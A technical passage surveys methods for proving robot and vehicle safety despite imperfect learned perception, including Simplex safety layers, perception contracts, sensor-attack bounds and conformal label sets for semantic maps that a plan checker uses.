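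In simulation, the researchers deleted a stationary vehicle from the mission layer's output while the car approached it. Below the calculated speed limit, outcomes were the same as if the car had braked from the first moment, but above it the car crashed more often. The calculation assumed a delay of 10 milliseconds, although the safety layer's two parts took up to 38 and 10 milliseconds. Using the longer delay would lower the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 m/s.

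The proof assumes that every beam that hits something solid returns to the sensor. Glass, mirrors and fog can prevent that, and the researchers exclude LiDAR spoofing. A mirror like the one that hid a traffic cone in the parking-lot tests would therefore be outside the guarantee. If the mission layer relies on the same LiDAR, the two layers still share a cause of failure, even though their software is different.

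The size condition matters indoors too. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the system to air taxis and uses a simpler rule. Each side of an obstacle must be long enough to catch two neighbouring beams. With beams 1 degree apart, each side must be about 17 cm long at a distance of 5 metres. A robot with this LiDAR could reliably detect a person's torso from there, but not a table leg.

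### Letting the safety layer use learned information

Such a simple detector makes a car overcautious, because it can't determine whether an obstacle is in the car's lane or the next one. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the safety layer use the lane positions that the learned driving model had worked out. If the obstacle is in the next lane, the car eases off the accelerator instead of braking hard. They tested this in a driving simulator, with ten runs per setting and an obstacle that the learned model always missed:

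| Test | Learned model alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs that finished the route | 10 | 1 | 7 |

In the first test, both protected cars stopped in front of the obstacle and stayed there. The safety layer can also send a missed obstacle's location to the planner so that the planner can find a route around it. The researchers tested this in another simulator, where the car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs.

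Learned information could bring the common-mode failure back into the safety layer, so the paper proves a rule forbidding the layer from using any output that also feeds the detector it monitors. Suppose a program that cleans up sensor data for the learned detector deletes a person by mistake. The detector then misses the person, and the safety layer may too if it uses the cleaned data. The layer may use lane positions because the obstacle detector doesn't depend on them. A checker that reads the planner's map has no such separation, since it gets all its information from the perception system whose mistakes it would need to catch.

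The rule only considers how programs pass results to one another. In the test car, one learned model produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR inputs. The researchers also assumed that the sensors never fail and, in the tests, that the lane positions were correct. The guarantee would not cover an attacker who could corrupt both outputs, and in that situation Synergistic Simplex is weaker than its predecessor, Perception Simplex. If an error has a 50% chance of passing along each link between programs, the paper's formulas give a 50% chance of system failure with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with no safety layer.

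### What a presence detector can't tell

Both systems deliberately leave out object types, because a car can avoid an object without identifying it. A fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why this can help. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) recount in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* that an Uber test car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and each time it stopped using the record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted her path. The Perception Simplex guarantee would not have covered her, because she was crossing the road, but a detector without object types can't lose the record of a person's movement by reclassifying them.

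Safety rules for plans, however, often depend on what an object is:

| Rule | What a presence detector can do |
|---|---|
| Do not hit anything | Enforce it, under the stated conditions |
| Do not enter a region with a person in it | Enforce it only by treating every obstacle as a person |
| Keep blades away from people | Keep the robot away from obstacles, but not identify the blade |
| Carry hot pans only when a supervisor is in the kitchen | Nothing, because the obstacle might be a coat stand |

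Perception Simplex would not correct a wrong label either, because it overrides the mission layer only when an obstacle is missing from that layer's list. If the office map labeled the person in the hallway as a mannequin, the safety layer would find an entry in the right place and would not override the plan.

A stricter design could treat any obstacle missing from the map as a person whenever that would add a restriction, and never when it would lift one. This would catch the person the map omitted from the hallway. But a delivery box left there would also close the hallway until the mapping software identified it.

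A separate detector is also limited by its range. While the robot is in the lobby, the checker may have to approve a visit to a storage room round the corner using only the shared map. The detector can't contribute anything until the robot gets there.

### Is simpler perception good enough?

Jackson and colleagues decided against giving a car's monitor its own simplified perception. They wanted a monitor simple enough to verify that rarely intervenes unnecessarily and prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions. In their view, a conventional monitor can have only two of these properties. Their example is snow, where LiDAR records reflections from the flakes. If the monitor counts the flakes as obstacles, the car brakes on an empty road. A crude filter may remove real obstacles too, while a good one needs software too complex to verify.

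They instead make the main system submit evidence for each action, by sending the monitor a certificate that contains the proposed action and a selection of readings signed by the sensor. To keep driving, a car could submit LiDAR points from beyond the stretch of road ahead, spaced closely enough that no large obstacle could fit between the beams. Sophisticated software can select the points and leave out any that come from snowflakes, but a small program is enough to check the selection. The researchers implemented this on a race car and formally verified the LiDAR check.

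In the office, the planner would have to submit readings showing that the hallway was clear. Missing information would lead to refusal, whereas with RoboGuard it can lead to approval. The monitor would still depend on the sensors being accurate, because a signature can't show that a mirror made a reading false.

### The case for assuring one shared model

Jha and colleagues doubt that a second perception system is worth building for checking whole plans. They support monitors with their own sensors that intervene at the last second, or that detect when a vehicle has left the conditions it was designed for. But a monitor that evaluates a plan several steps ahead, as a plan checker does, needs a detailed model of the world. If it builds that model with conventional software, the model will probably be less accurate than the main system's and cause false alarms. If conventional software were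 good enough, the main system could use it too. A monitor that uses machine learning has the same weaknesses as the main system, and is developed with less money and less testing.

They conclude that developers should focus on ensuring that one model is accurate enough that any plan that is safe in the model is also safe in the world. The model may be too cautious and cause the checker to reject some safe plans, but it must not cause the checker to approve unsafe ones.

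One proposed way to keep the model accurate is to use it to predict what each sensor will report next. A small difference between prediction and report suggests that the model is right, while a large one means that a sensor has failed, the model is wrong or something unexpected has happened. For example, a camera might identify a van on a motorway, then report a bicycle as the car gets closer because the van has a picture of one on its rear doors. The model predicted a van, so the mismatch triggers a second, slower program, which takes into account that bicycles aren't allowed on motorways. That program can also add "ghosts", objects that might be hidden from view, such as a car behind a truck.

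Jha and colleagues acknowledge that this method's main weakness is objects the perception system never detects. Suppose the system can't detect red cars. The model then predicts no red cars, the sensors report none, and the predictions match until the vehicle hits one. Similarly, a person who suddenly vanished from the sensor data in the office would cause a large prediction error, but a person the system had never detected would cause none. The researchers want developers to eliminate such blind spots by comparing the model with known scenes over millions of miles of simulated driving. In slides with the same title, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022) state the assumptions that different sensors fail independently and that the learned software has no systematic flaws, but an attacker looks for exactly such flaws. The 2020 paper is purely conceptual, so it has no measurements to compare with those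 from Perception Simplex.

### Why safety engineers ask for separate inputs

Aviation engineers have a practical reason to keep a monitor's inputs separate from the software it watches. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes runtime assurance, a common design in which a monitor with trusted inputs watches software that nobody can fully verify. Developers must assure the monitor to a higher standard than that software. If the monitor uses data that the software has already processed, the processing must also meet the monitor's standard. For a plan checker, this would mean assuring the object detector, tracker and localization software as thoroughly as the checker itself. Fenn and colleagues note that there is no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates even for a single machine-learning component.

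They also describe a monitor that uses its own sensors to detect conditions known to make the main perception unreliable, such as poor light. Detecting these conditions is far easier than interpreting a whole scene. An office robot could stay out of a hallway that is too dark for its camera without determining what is in it. However, the monitor protects only against conditions that its designers thought of.

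Fenn and colleagues report the case for a shared model without rebutting it, and leave its assessment to later work. The two sides are closer than they seem, because Jha and colleagues object to a second attempt at understanding the whole scene, and a monitor can be useful without one. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, accept that a simpler monitor can catch only some perception errors. Their monitor compares the reported objects with a grid made directly from LiDAR points and checks that each object's movement is physically possible. They aimed to catch position errors of about 1 metre and speed errors of about 3 m/s, which are typically large enough to matter in traffic.

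Such a monitor might detect that an office map shows someone on the wrong side of a doorway. But if the error arose because the robot misjudged its own position, the person's mapped position and the LiDAR points would shift together and still match.

Designers who claim that two channels are independent need to justify it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety-argument templates for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, ask designers to list "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. For two obstacle detectors, these might include a shared sensor, the same training images or a common position estimate.

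### How many sensors an attacker can control

Adding sensors helps only if enough of them stay honest. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014), in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how many that is for a simplified system. It has p sensors, and an attacker can make up to q of them report anything. The system's state x, such as its position and speed, follows

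x(t + 1) = Ax(t),  y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t),

where y contains the sensor readings and e contains the attacker's changes, which are zero for honest sensors. The matrices A and C, which are known, describe how the state evolves and what each sensor measures. Software can always recover the true state from a series of readings if, and only if, any two different states would produce different honest readings in more than 2q sensors.

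Suppose two states differ in only 2q readings. An attacker could falsify half of those readings to match the wrong state. Each state would then disagree with q sensors, and the data would not show which q readings were false. Software can therefore recover the true state only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. For example, suppose at most one sensor is under attack. If three sensors measure the distance to a wall and report 4, 4 and 9 metres, the software can conclude that the distance is 4 metres. With only two sensors, reporting 4 and 9 metres, it can detect the conflict but not resolve it.

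The theorem assumes known, linear motion and a fixed set of attacked sensors, and its basic form also assumes noiseless readings. The labels in a semantic map don't follow linear equations, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but its counting argument is still useful. A sensor counts only if it can distinguish the possibilities in question. If only a camera can distinguish a knife from a spatula, adding LiDAR doesn't make the label harder to corrupt.

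Two cameras that feed the same vision model should count as one source for an object's label, although the second camera still protects against a dirty lens or a blocked view. If a sticker reading "spatula" on a knife is visible to both cameras, the model will tend to make the same mistake with each image. With three such cameras, the sticker could corrupt all three labels, and a majority vote would then confirm the error. Using a different vision model for each camera helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes, but they can share a weakness, such as being misled by written words.

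## Perception contracts and assume-guarantee proofs

Separate detectors and extra sensors make a false map less likely to go unnoticed, but they don't establish how accurate perception has to be. A proof that a robot is safe must specify that accuracy, and it can't rely on an exact description of how a neural network responds to every possible image, because nobody can write one.

Assume-guarantee reasoning gets round the problem by splitting the proof. The designer chooses a condition A that perception has to meet, such as reporting distances to within 15 centimetres. One half of the proof shows that the rest of the robot is safe whenever A holds, and the other half shows that perception always meets A. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, state the rule in this form:

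if ⟨A⟩ N ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ H ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ N ∥ H ⟨P⟩.

Here H is the perception system, N is the rest of the robot, and P is the safety property. ⟨A⟩ N ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains N and satisfies A also satisfies P. The word "true" means that no assumption is needed, and N ∥ H denotes the two parts running together.

RoboGuard's theorem belongs to the first half of such a proof. The second half, about the accuracy of the map, is missing.

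### The two conditions in a perception contract

A perception contract is a stated bound on how far perception may err, under named conditions, from which engineers can prove the safety of the whole system. Let x be the true state of the robot and its surroundings, and e the conditions, such as lighting and weather. Perception reports the value h(x, e), the controller g turns that value into an action, and f gives the state that results. For every true state x, the contract specifies a set C(x) of acceptable reports. Over a set of safe states R and a set of conditions E, it requires:

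- Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ C(x) for every x in R and every e in E.
- Correctness: f(x, g(z)) ∈ R for every x in R and every z in C(x).

If the robot starts in R, conformance implies that the first report is in C(x), and correctness then implies that the next state is in R. The same argument applies at every later step, so the robot never leaves R.

A larger set C(x) is easier for perception to conform to, but it makes safety harder to prove because it contains more reports that could lead the robot into danger. Perception would always conform to a set that allowed every possible report, but that set would usually be too broad for a safety proof.

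### A robot that brakes too late

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall. It needs 0.4 metres to stop, it moves 0.1 metres between readings, and its distance readings are accurate to within 0.15 metres. For a true distance x, the contract is

C(x) = [x − 0.15, x + 0.15],

and R contains every distance of at least 0.4 metres, because from there the robot can still stop.

The robot should brake when the reading falls to some threshold T. If it reads more than T and keeps going, the true distance is more than T − 0.15, and after the next 0.1 metres it is more than T − 0.25. This must be at least 0.4, so

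T = 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.65 metres.

With this threshold, correctness holds for every reading the contract allows. In the worst case, the wall is just over 0.5 metres away and the robot's reading is just over 0.65 metres. The robot keeps moving, brakes at the next reading and stops just short of the wall.

Now suppose an attacker spoofs the sensor so that every reading is 0.5 metres too long. To keep the numbers simple, the table leaves out ordinary error:

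| True distance | Honest reading | What the robot does | Spoofed reading | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 0.7 m | Continues | 1.2 m | Continues |
| 0.6 m | 0.6 m | Brakes and stops 0.2 m from the wall | 1.1 m | Continues |
| 0.4 m | – | – | 0.9 m | Continues past the last safe braking point |
| 0.2 m | – | – | 0.7 m | Continues |
| 0.1 m | – | – | 0.6 m | Brakes and hits the wall |

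If the brakes slow the robot at a constant rate, it hits the wall at about 87% of its original speed. The proof is still correct, because it guarantees safety only when every reading is within 0.15 metres of the truth, and the spoofed readings had larger errors than that.

The designer could widen the contract to cover this attack. Allowing for 0.5 metres of spoofing on top of the ordinary error raises the threshold to 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.65 = 1.15 metres. The robot would then be safe from this attacker, but it could never get close enough to a table to pick anything up. If there is no limit on the distance an attacker can add, no threshold is large enough.

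### Building a contract from simulated images

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues built an early contract of this kind for a simulated lane-keeping car in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021). A neural network called LaneNet processes the camera image, and further software estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The researchers divided the possible positions and angles into as many as 160 cells and collected at least 300 images for each cell, covering three road types and two lighting conditions.

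A simple formula, fitted separately for each cell, predicts the reported values from the true ones and so captures any consistent bias in the network. An optimization program then found the largest region around that prediction in which every report would keep the car from drifting further off course. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs against stated requirements, verified the controller's code with the contract in place of the camera and the network.

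This method constructs a contract that guarantees the required property whenever the perception reports stay within it, then measures how often the network's reports conform. With the finest division, more than 90% of reports conformed in several cells, but hardly any did near the lane centre. The proof required the car's tracking error never to grow from one step to the next, and a perfectly centred car can meet that requirement only with a perfect report. Hsieh and colleagues consider this a minor problem because a centred car is in little danger. Low conformance can therefore result from an overly strict property as well as from a poor network.

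### Finding the conditions that break a contract

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) starts from conformance instead. Its algorithm fits a bound that a chosen share of perception reports must fall within, then computes every state the aircraft could reach if perception returned any value within that bound. If some of those states are unsafe, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, drops the conditions in which perception was least accurate, and fits a new contract. It stops when it finds either a proof of safety for the remaining conditions or a case in which the aircraft is certain to fail.

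They applied it in simulation to an aircraft landing by camera from 2.3 kilometres out, and to a drone flying through a series of gates:

| | Aircraft landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Brightness and sun angle | Brightness and fog |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Reports within the final contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe runs under the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
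| Safe runs under the dropped conditions | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |

The dropped conditions included normal brightness with a low sun, which made the runway too bright for the network to find its markings. With the sun at the same angle on a dimmer day, the extra light helped and perception was reliable. A designer writing the conditions by hand might well have included the first case and left out the second.

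The proof requires every report to lie within the contract, and 92.4% is well short of that. In the 30 test landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 reports met the contract, so roughly 14 per landing did not. All 30 aircraft still stayed within the safe corridor, although one reached states outside the range calculated in the proof. Because the proof's premise was false during a typical landing, the evidence that these landings are safe comes partly from the simulations.

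*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that perception error also depends on where the robot is. It adds that verification tools can fail even with reasonably tight error bounds, because the number of possible states grows too large to compute.

### Deriving the requirement without examining the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues instead leave the network out of the analysis and calculate what it would have to output for the rest of the system to be safe. Their example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. It must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. In the simplest version, the aircraft's position and heading each have three possible values (left, centre or right), so the network has nine possible outputs.

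The method assumes perception can report anything and finds the sequences of reports that lead to a violation. It then works backwards to rule out each report after which the rest of the system could no longer avoid a violation. This leaves the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive requirement on perception that still guarantees safety in this aircraft. Any perception system that doesn't meet it can cause a violation.

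The weakest assumption often allows wrong reports. If the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine reports are safe, though only one of them is accurate, because all three make the controller correctly turn left. In the braking example, the weakest assumption is that the reading is at most 0.65 metres whenever the wall is less than 0.5 metres away. At greater distances, the reading can be very wrong without causing a collision. Such errors are like wrong map entries that don't affect safety.

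A robot can't check this requirement while it moves, because it doesn't know its true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derived a stricter version that refers only to the reports, and used it as a monitor that aborts the run when a forbidden sequence of reports appears. The monitor is small, with 7 states for nine possible reports and 301 for 303 reports, and the larger version took 82 seconds to compute.

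The guarantee holds however wrong the reports are, even if an attacker chooses them. The aircraft starts from a known position and responds predictably to steering, so the monitor can determine which commands might take it off the taxiway. The proof therefore depends on a model of the aircraft's movement rather than on perception, and a strong gust of wind could invalidate it. The monitor also aborts many runs. The researchers calculated, using error rates from 11,108 images, that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

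A plan checker would have trouble using this kind of monitor to protect people. The taxiing aircraft moves only in response to its own controller, but a person can walk into the hallway at any time. If the reports can be arbitrarily wrong, the checker can't conclude from any sequence of them that the hallway is empty, and the only safe policy is never to enter it.

### Correcting reports while the robot moves

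A contract gives the reports that are acceptable for a true state, but a moving robot has the report and needs the true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, turn the contract round. For a report z, they compute

C⁻¹(z) = {x : z ∈ C(x)},

the set of true states that could have produced it. Their software picks the most dangerous state in that set and has the controller act as though it were the real one.

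In the braking example, a reading of 0.65 metres could come from any true distance between 0.5 and 0.8 metres. The most dangerous of these is 0.5 metres, the distance at which a robot with perfect perception would have to brake. The designer can therefore write the controller for perfect perception and let the correction add the safety margin.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays safe if perception conforms to the contract. They tested it on a simulated car following another vehicle in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car finished all 54 safely with perfect perception. When it used neural networks for perception, it collided or left its lane in 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe, and the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

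The researchers traced all 12 remaining failures to violations of the conformance condition. They had learned the reversed contract from about 5,000 pairs of true and reported values, and on test data its set of possible states contained the true state 91.2% of the time. In the 12 failures, the set sometimes left out the true state, so the most dangerous state in the set was less dangerous than the true one.

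A similar method has worked on a real drone. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a network to turn each estimate of a landing pad's position into a region that should contain the true position. The region missed the true position in less than 0.2% of test cases. The drone landed safely within a target area 10 centimetres across when it used these regions, but failed without them. Most of the error came from a timing mismatch between the camera and the system that tracked the drone, which produces much more regular errors than an attacker would.

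Correction does not help against the spoofed distance sensor. When the true distance is 0.4 metres, the sensor reads 0.9 metres, and the reversed contract gives a range of 0.75 to 1.05 metres. The robot would act on the lower end of that range, 0.75 metres, and keep going.

### A contract for a semantic map

The contracts for lanes, runways and walls all concern a few numbers. For the office rule, a plan checker needs a contract about people, such as "every person within r metres is present in the map, labelled as a person, and placed within δ of their true position". In symbols, for every person q in the real scene,

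|q − robot| ≤ r → there is an entry m with label(m) = person and |position(m) − q| ≤ δ.

If this holds, the checker can enforce the office rule by banning every region within δ of a person's map entry, instead of only the region that contains the entry. A person in the hallway has an entry at most δ from the hallway, so the ban applies even if the map puts them on the wrong side of the door. With δ at half a metre, the checker would also ban the hallway when someone is standing in the lobby 30 centimetres from it, which is a false refusal.

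The contract covers only people within r metres. If r is 10 and the hallway is 15 metres long, the map may omit someone at the far end, so the checker can't approve the whole hallway from the lobby. The contract also allows the map to contain people who aren't there. This is harmless for the office rule, but the kitchen rule about hot pans needs the reverse contract, in which every supervisor on the map is really present.

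Verifying this contract is harder than verifying a distance bound, partly because there is no margin to widen. If a distance sensor turns out to be accurate to 0.20 metres instead of 0.15, the robot can brake 5 centimetres earlier. But if the contract accepts a map without the person, nothing in the map makes the checker ban the hallway, and correctness fails.

The number of situations to test is also much larger. Hsieh and colleagues needed at least 48,000 images for their finest division, which varied only the car's position and angle. With one person in a room, the variables include the person's position (two numbers), facing direction and posture, as well as the lighting. Ten steps for each of these five variables would give 100,000 cells, or 30 million images at 300 per cell. Varying the person's clothing or adding a second person would require even more.

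Some violations are unavoidable however good the detector is. A person behind a pillar may be 3 metres away and invisible to every sensor on the robot, so the contract must also allow the map to mark that space as unknown. Map entries also become outdated. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s moves half a metre in about 0.3 seconds, so either δ must grow with the age of the entry or the entry must expire.

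In the lane-keeping study, the researchers could also verify correctness because the controller was ordinary code. RoboGuard's formulas come from a language model, and the tools that verify ordinary code can't check a language model in the same way. A proof would therefore need the version of the office rule that ordinary code fills in from the map.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that perception output every label, such as "pedestrian", with the evidence for it, the place and time for which it is valid, a measure of uncertainty, and the conditions under which the detector is reliable. The paper also points out that an entry can have the right format and still invalidate all the reasoning that follows. For example, "person in lobby" is correctly formatted even if the person is in the hallway.

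With this extra information, a program could monitor some of the contract's assumptions while the robot works. It could measure the brightness of the room, the age of each entry and the uncertainty in the robot's position, and mark a region as unknown when any of these goes outside its tested range. But Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some properties depend on facts that are unavailable while the system runs. One such fact is whether the map has missed a person, since a robot that could detect the omission could also correct it.

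### Inputs that an adversary chooses

All the data-based contracts measure conformance on samples. Let p̂ be the share of n independent samples that conform, and p the true share for the process that generated them. Li and colleagues use a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, which states that with probability at least 1 − α,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

With 40,000 samples and α at 0.1%, the last term is about 0.9 percentage points, so a measured 92.4% would mean a true share of at least 91.5%. The inequality strictly requires samples that were not used to fit the contract, but their algorithm uses the same samples for fitting and measurement. Such a bound improves on the lane-keeping study, which *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticizes for measuring conformance without formally stating how well the measurement carries over to new cases.

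However, p is an average over the sampling process, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs by that process. Suppose two perception systems give identical reports on every ordinary image, but one fails whenever a certain printed patch is in view. If the samples contain no patches, both systems get the same score, however large n is. The backdoored object detector that outscored the original on clean images is a real example. Hsieh and colleagues warn that even without an attacker, the measured share is a probability of safety only if the samples match the robot's operating conditions. For the same reason, a conformance figure can supply the map-error term in the bound on false approvals only for ordinary use.

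Adding attacks to the test samples helps only with those attacks. To cover an adversary, a contract must specify what the adversary can do and hold for everything within that limit. The braking robot's contract would do this with a threshold of 1.15 metres.

Combining sensors can reduce the simulation needed to support such a contract. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) analyse an emergency brake that measures the distance to the car ahead with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. In their example, the radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the radar and laser readings are within the error bound, and so is the median, because it must equal one of them or lie between them. The researchers can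 therefore prove accuracy in these conditions and use simulation only for the rest.

This example was not designed for attacks, but the argument works whatever the camera reports, so an attacker who controls only the camera can't push the median outside the bound. The argument now depends on the attacker being unable to corrupt the radar or the laser. A designer can examine that assumption by asking who can get near the robot and with what equipment, but not by testing more camera images.

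### How often researchers state their assumptions

A proof is useful to a robot's owner only if its assumptions are specific enough to check. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on machines controlled by software, such as robots and self-driving cars, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often held only for particular starting conditions. The papers often did not fully specify their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated what they assumed about neural networks.

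The review excluded security research, so it doesn't show how often papers in that field specify what an attacker can do, though its categories include assumptions about faults and tampering, such as spoofing. The reviewers ask researchers to describe and test their assumptions about sensing and perception.

The RoboGuard paper lists an accurate world model among its method's requirements, but a building manager cannot test that requirement as stated. The contract about people would be testable if it specified values for r and δ, the lighting and crowding conditions in which someone had measured it, and which sensors an attacker could reach.

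## Checking plans with calibrated confidence in the map

Perception contracts limit how wrong a map may be. A checker can also account for uncertainty in the map, but only if the mapping software passes it on. Suppose one cell of the hallway floor in a labelled grid has scores of 0.60 for "free", 0.22 for "box" and 0.18 for "person". If the software keeps only the top label, it stores the cell as free, and the checker approves the plan without receiving the 0.18 score for "person".

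Passing along all three scores is not enough, because they aren't true probabilities. Neural networks usually produce such scores with the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive ones that add up to 1. The scores would be calibrated if about 18% of the cells that score 0.18 for "person" contained one, but softmax doesn't ensure this. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, warn that networks can be overconfident and that their uncertainty estimates often get worse in surroundings that differ from the training data.

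### Plans that are safe in every likely map

Fu, Atanasov and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Temporal Logic Planning in Probabilistic Semantic Maps*, combined LTL with a map that stores a probability distribution for each landmark's position instead of a single point. From these distributions, their software works out a set of likely maps, R, that contains the true map with a chosen probability δ, such as 95%. A plan p must obey the safety rules in all of them:

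p ⊨ φ<sub>M</sub> for every M in R.

If the true map is in R, the plan is also safe in reality, so it is safe with probability at least δ. For example, if a robot must stay 1 metre from a person whose position is uncertain by half a metre, it has to stay 1.5 metres from the estimated position.

In one simulation, the robot's task included visiting a triangular landmark. When the required confidence was 95%, the robot skipped a triangle whose position was too uncertain and took a less efficient route to one it could locate more precisely. When the required confidence was 50%, it went to the first triangle.

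The method only covers uncertainty about where objects are. Fu and colleagues assumed that the robot knew every landmark's class and left uncertain classes for future work, so the method can't represent uncertainty about whether an object is a person or a mannequin. The 95% also depends on a correct sensor model, which describes how readings vary around the truth. If the model allows for errors of 20 centimetres and a spoofed position estimate moves a person by 3 metres, the true map is far outside R.

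### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the truth at a chosen rate. It needs no sensor model. Instead, it measures how wrong the scores were on examples with known answers. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the recipe. Calculate an error score for each of K calibration examples, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position

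p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the allowed failure rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A new example's error score will be no larger than this value with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof relies on the fact that, if the new example comes from the same source as the K old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all K + 1 scores. With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, p is 90, and the new score has at least a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee holds regardless of the neural network's quality, but a poor network produces larger error scores and therefore larger sets of answers.

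A 90% target needs at least 9 calibration examples, a 99% target needs 99, and a 99.9% target needs 999. With fewer, p is larger than K and the method has to keep every possible answer.

### A set of labels for every cell

Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, applied the method to a labelled grid. Their calibration examples are whole environments in which the true label of every cell is known. The robot drives through each one, building its map as usual, and the software calculates

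s = max (1 − probability the map gives to the true label),

where the maximum is over every cell the robot has detected, every moment and every path it could take. One bad cell at one bad moment therefore sets the score for the whole environment.

The researchers had to use the worst-case score, which covers all the cells on a path together, because a plan depends on many cells at once. If each of 100 cells had a 99% chance of a correct label set, and their errors were independent, all 100 sets would be correct only 37% of the time. Nobody can test every path, so the researchers used 10 random paths per environment.

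In a new environment, the software takes the calibrated score ŝ and keeps, for each cell, every label with a probability of at least 1 − ŝ. Suppose there are 99 calibration environments, the target is 90%, and the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The software then keeps every label with at least 0.15:

| Cell | Free | Box | Person | Labels kept | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear floor | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Free | Free |
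| Doubtful cell | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Free, box, person | Person |

The planner treats each cell as if it had the most cautious label in its set. Sundarsingh and colleagues use the label with the largest required distance, which was 4 metres for a person and half a metre for a tree. Under the office rule, the most cautious label is "person", so the checker bans the hallway.

If no safe path to the goal exists, the robot moves to a safe place near a cell that has several possible labels and observes the cell again, which may rule out enough labels to open a safe path. In the office, the robot could look down the hallway from the doorway. If "person" fell below 0.15, the checker would lift the ban.

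A plan checker needs one change to this method, because the most cautious label for a cell depends on the rule. Under the kitchen rule about hot pans, the cautious choice is to treat a cell that could be "supervisor" or "free" as "free". When two rules have different cautious labels for the same cell, no single label is safest, so the checker has to test the plan against each possibility, as Fu and colleagues do with their likely maps.

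### What the sets achieved and cost

Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated on 50 simulated outdoor environments and tested on 61 others. Each contained a car, a truck, nine trees and a person, often close to a tree. They compared their planner with one that used only the top label and one that built label sets by treating the map's probabilities as true:

| Planner | Target | Every set contained the true label | Mission succeeded | Path length |
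|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top label only | – | 10.17% | 65.57% | 48.9 m |
| Probabilities taken as true | 90% | 41.67% | 76.67% | 66.1 m |
| Probabilities taken as true | 95% | 58.33% | 93.33% | 69.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 85% | 86.89% | 95.08% | 69.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 90% | 90.16% | 96.72% | 71.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 95% | 93.36% | 98.36% | 74.7 m |

The second planner shows that raw map probabilities can be misleading. Each of its sets was meant to contain the truth for a single cell 95% of the time. The test was stricter, requiring all the sets in an environment to contain the truth, and they did so in only 58% of environments. The conformal sets came close to each target but fell slightly short at 95%, which the researchers attribute to the limited number of environments and paths.

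Most of the other planners' failures involved partly hidden objects. In one example, the map's top label for a person behind some trees was "tree", so the first planner came too close. The second planner's set also contained only "tree". The conformal set contained "tree", "human" and "free space", and the robot kept its distance.

Missions succeeded more often than the label sets were right, probably because many of the wrong cells were nowhere near the robot's route. The extra safety required a longer path. At the 90% target, the path was 47% longer than with top labels, and the robot spent about a fifth of it exploring. An office with one narrow hallway might have no detour, in which case the same caution would mean refusing the mission.

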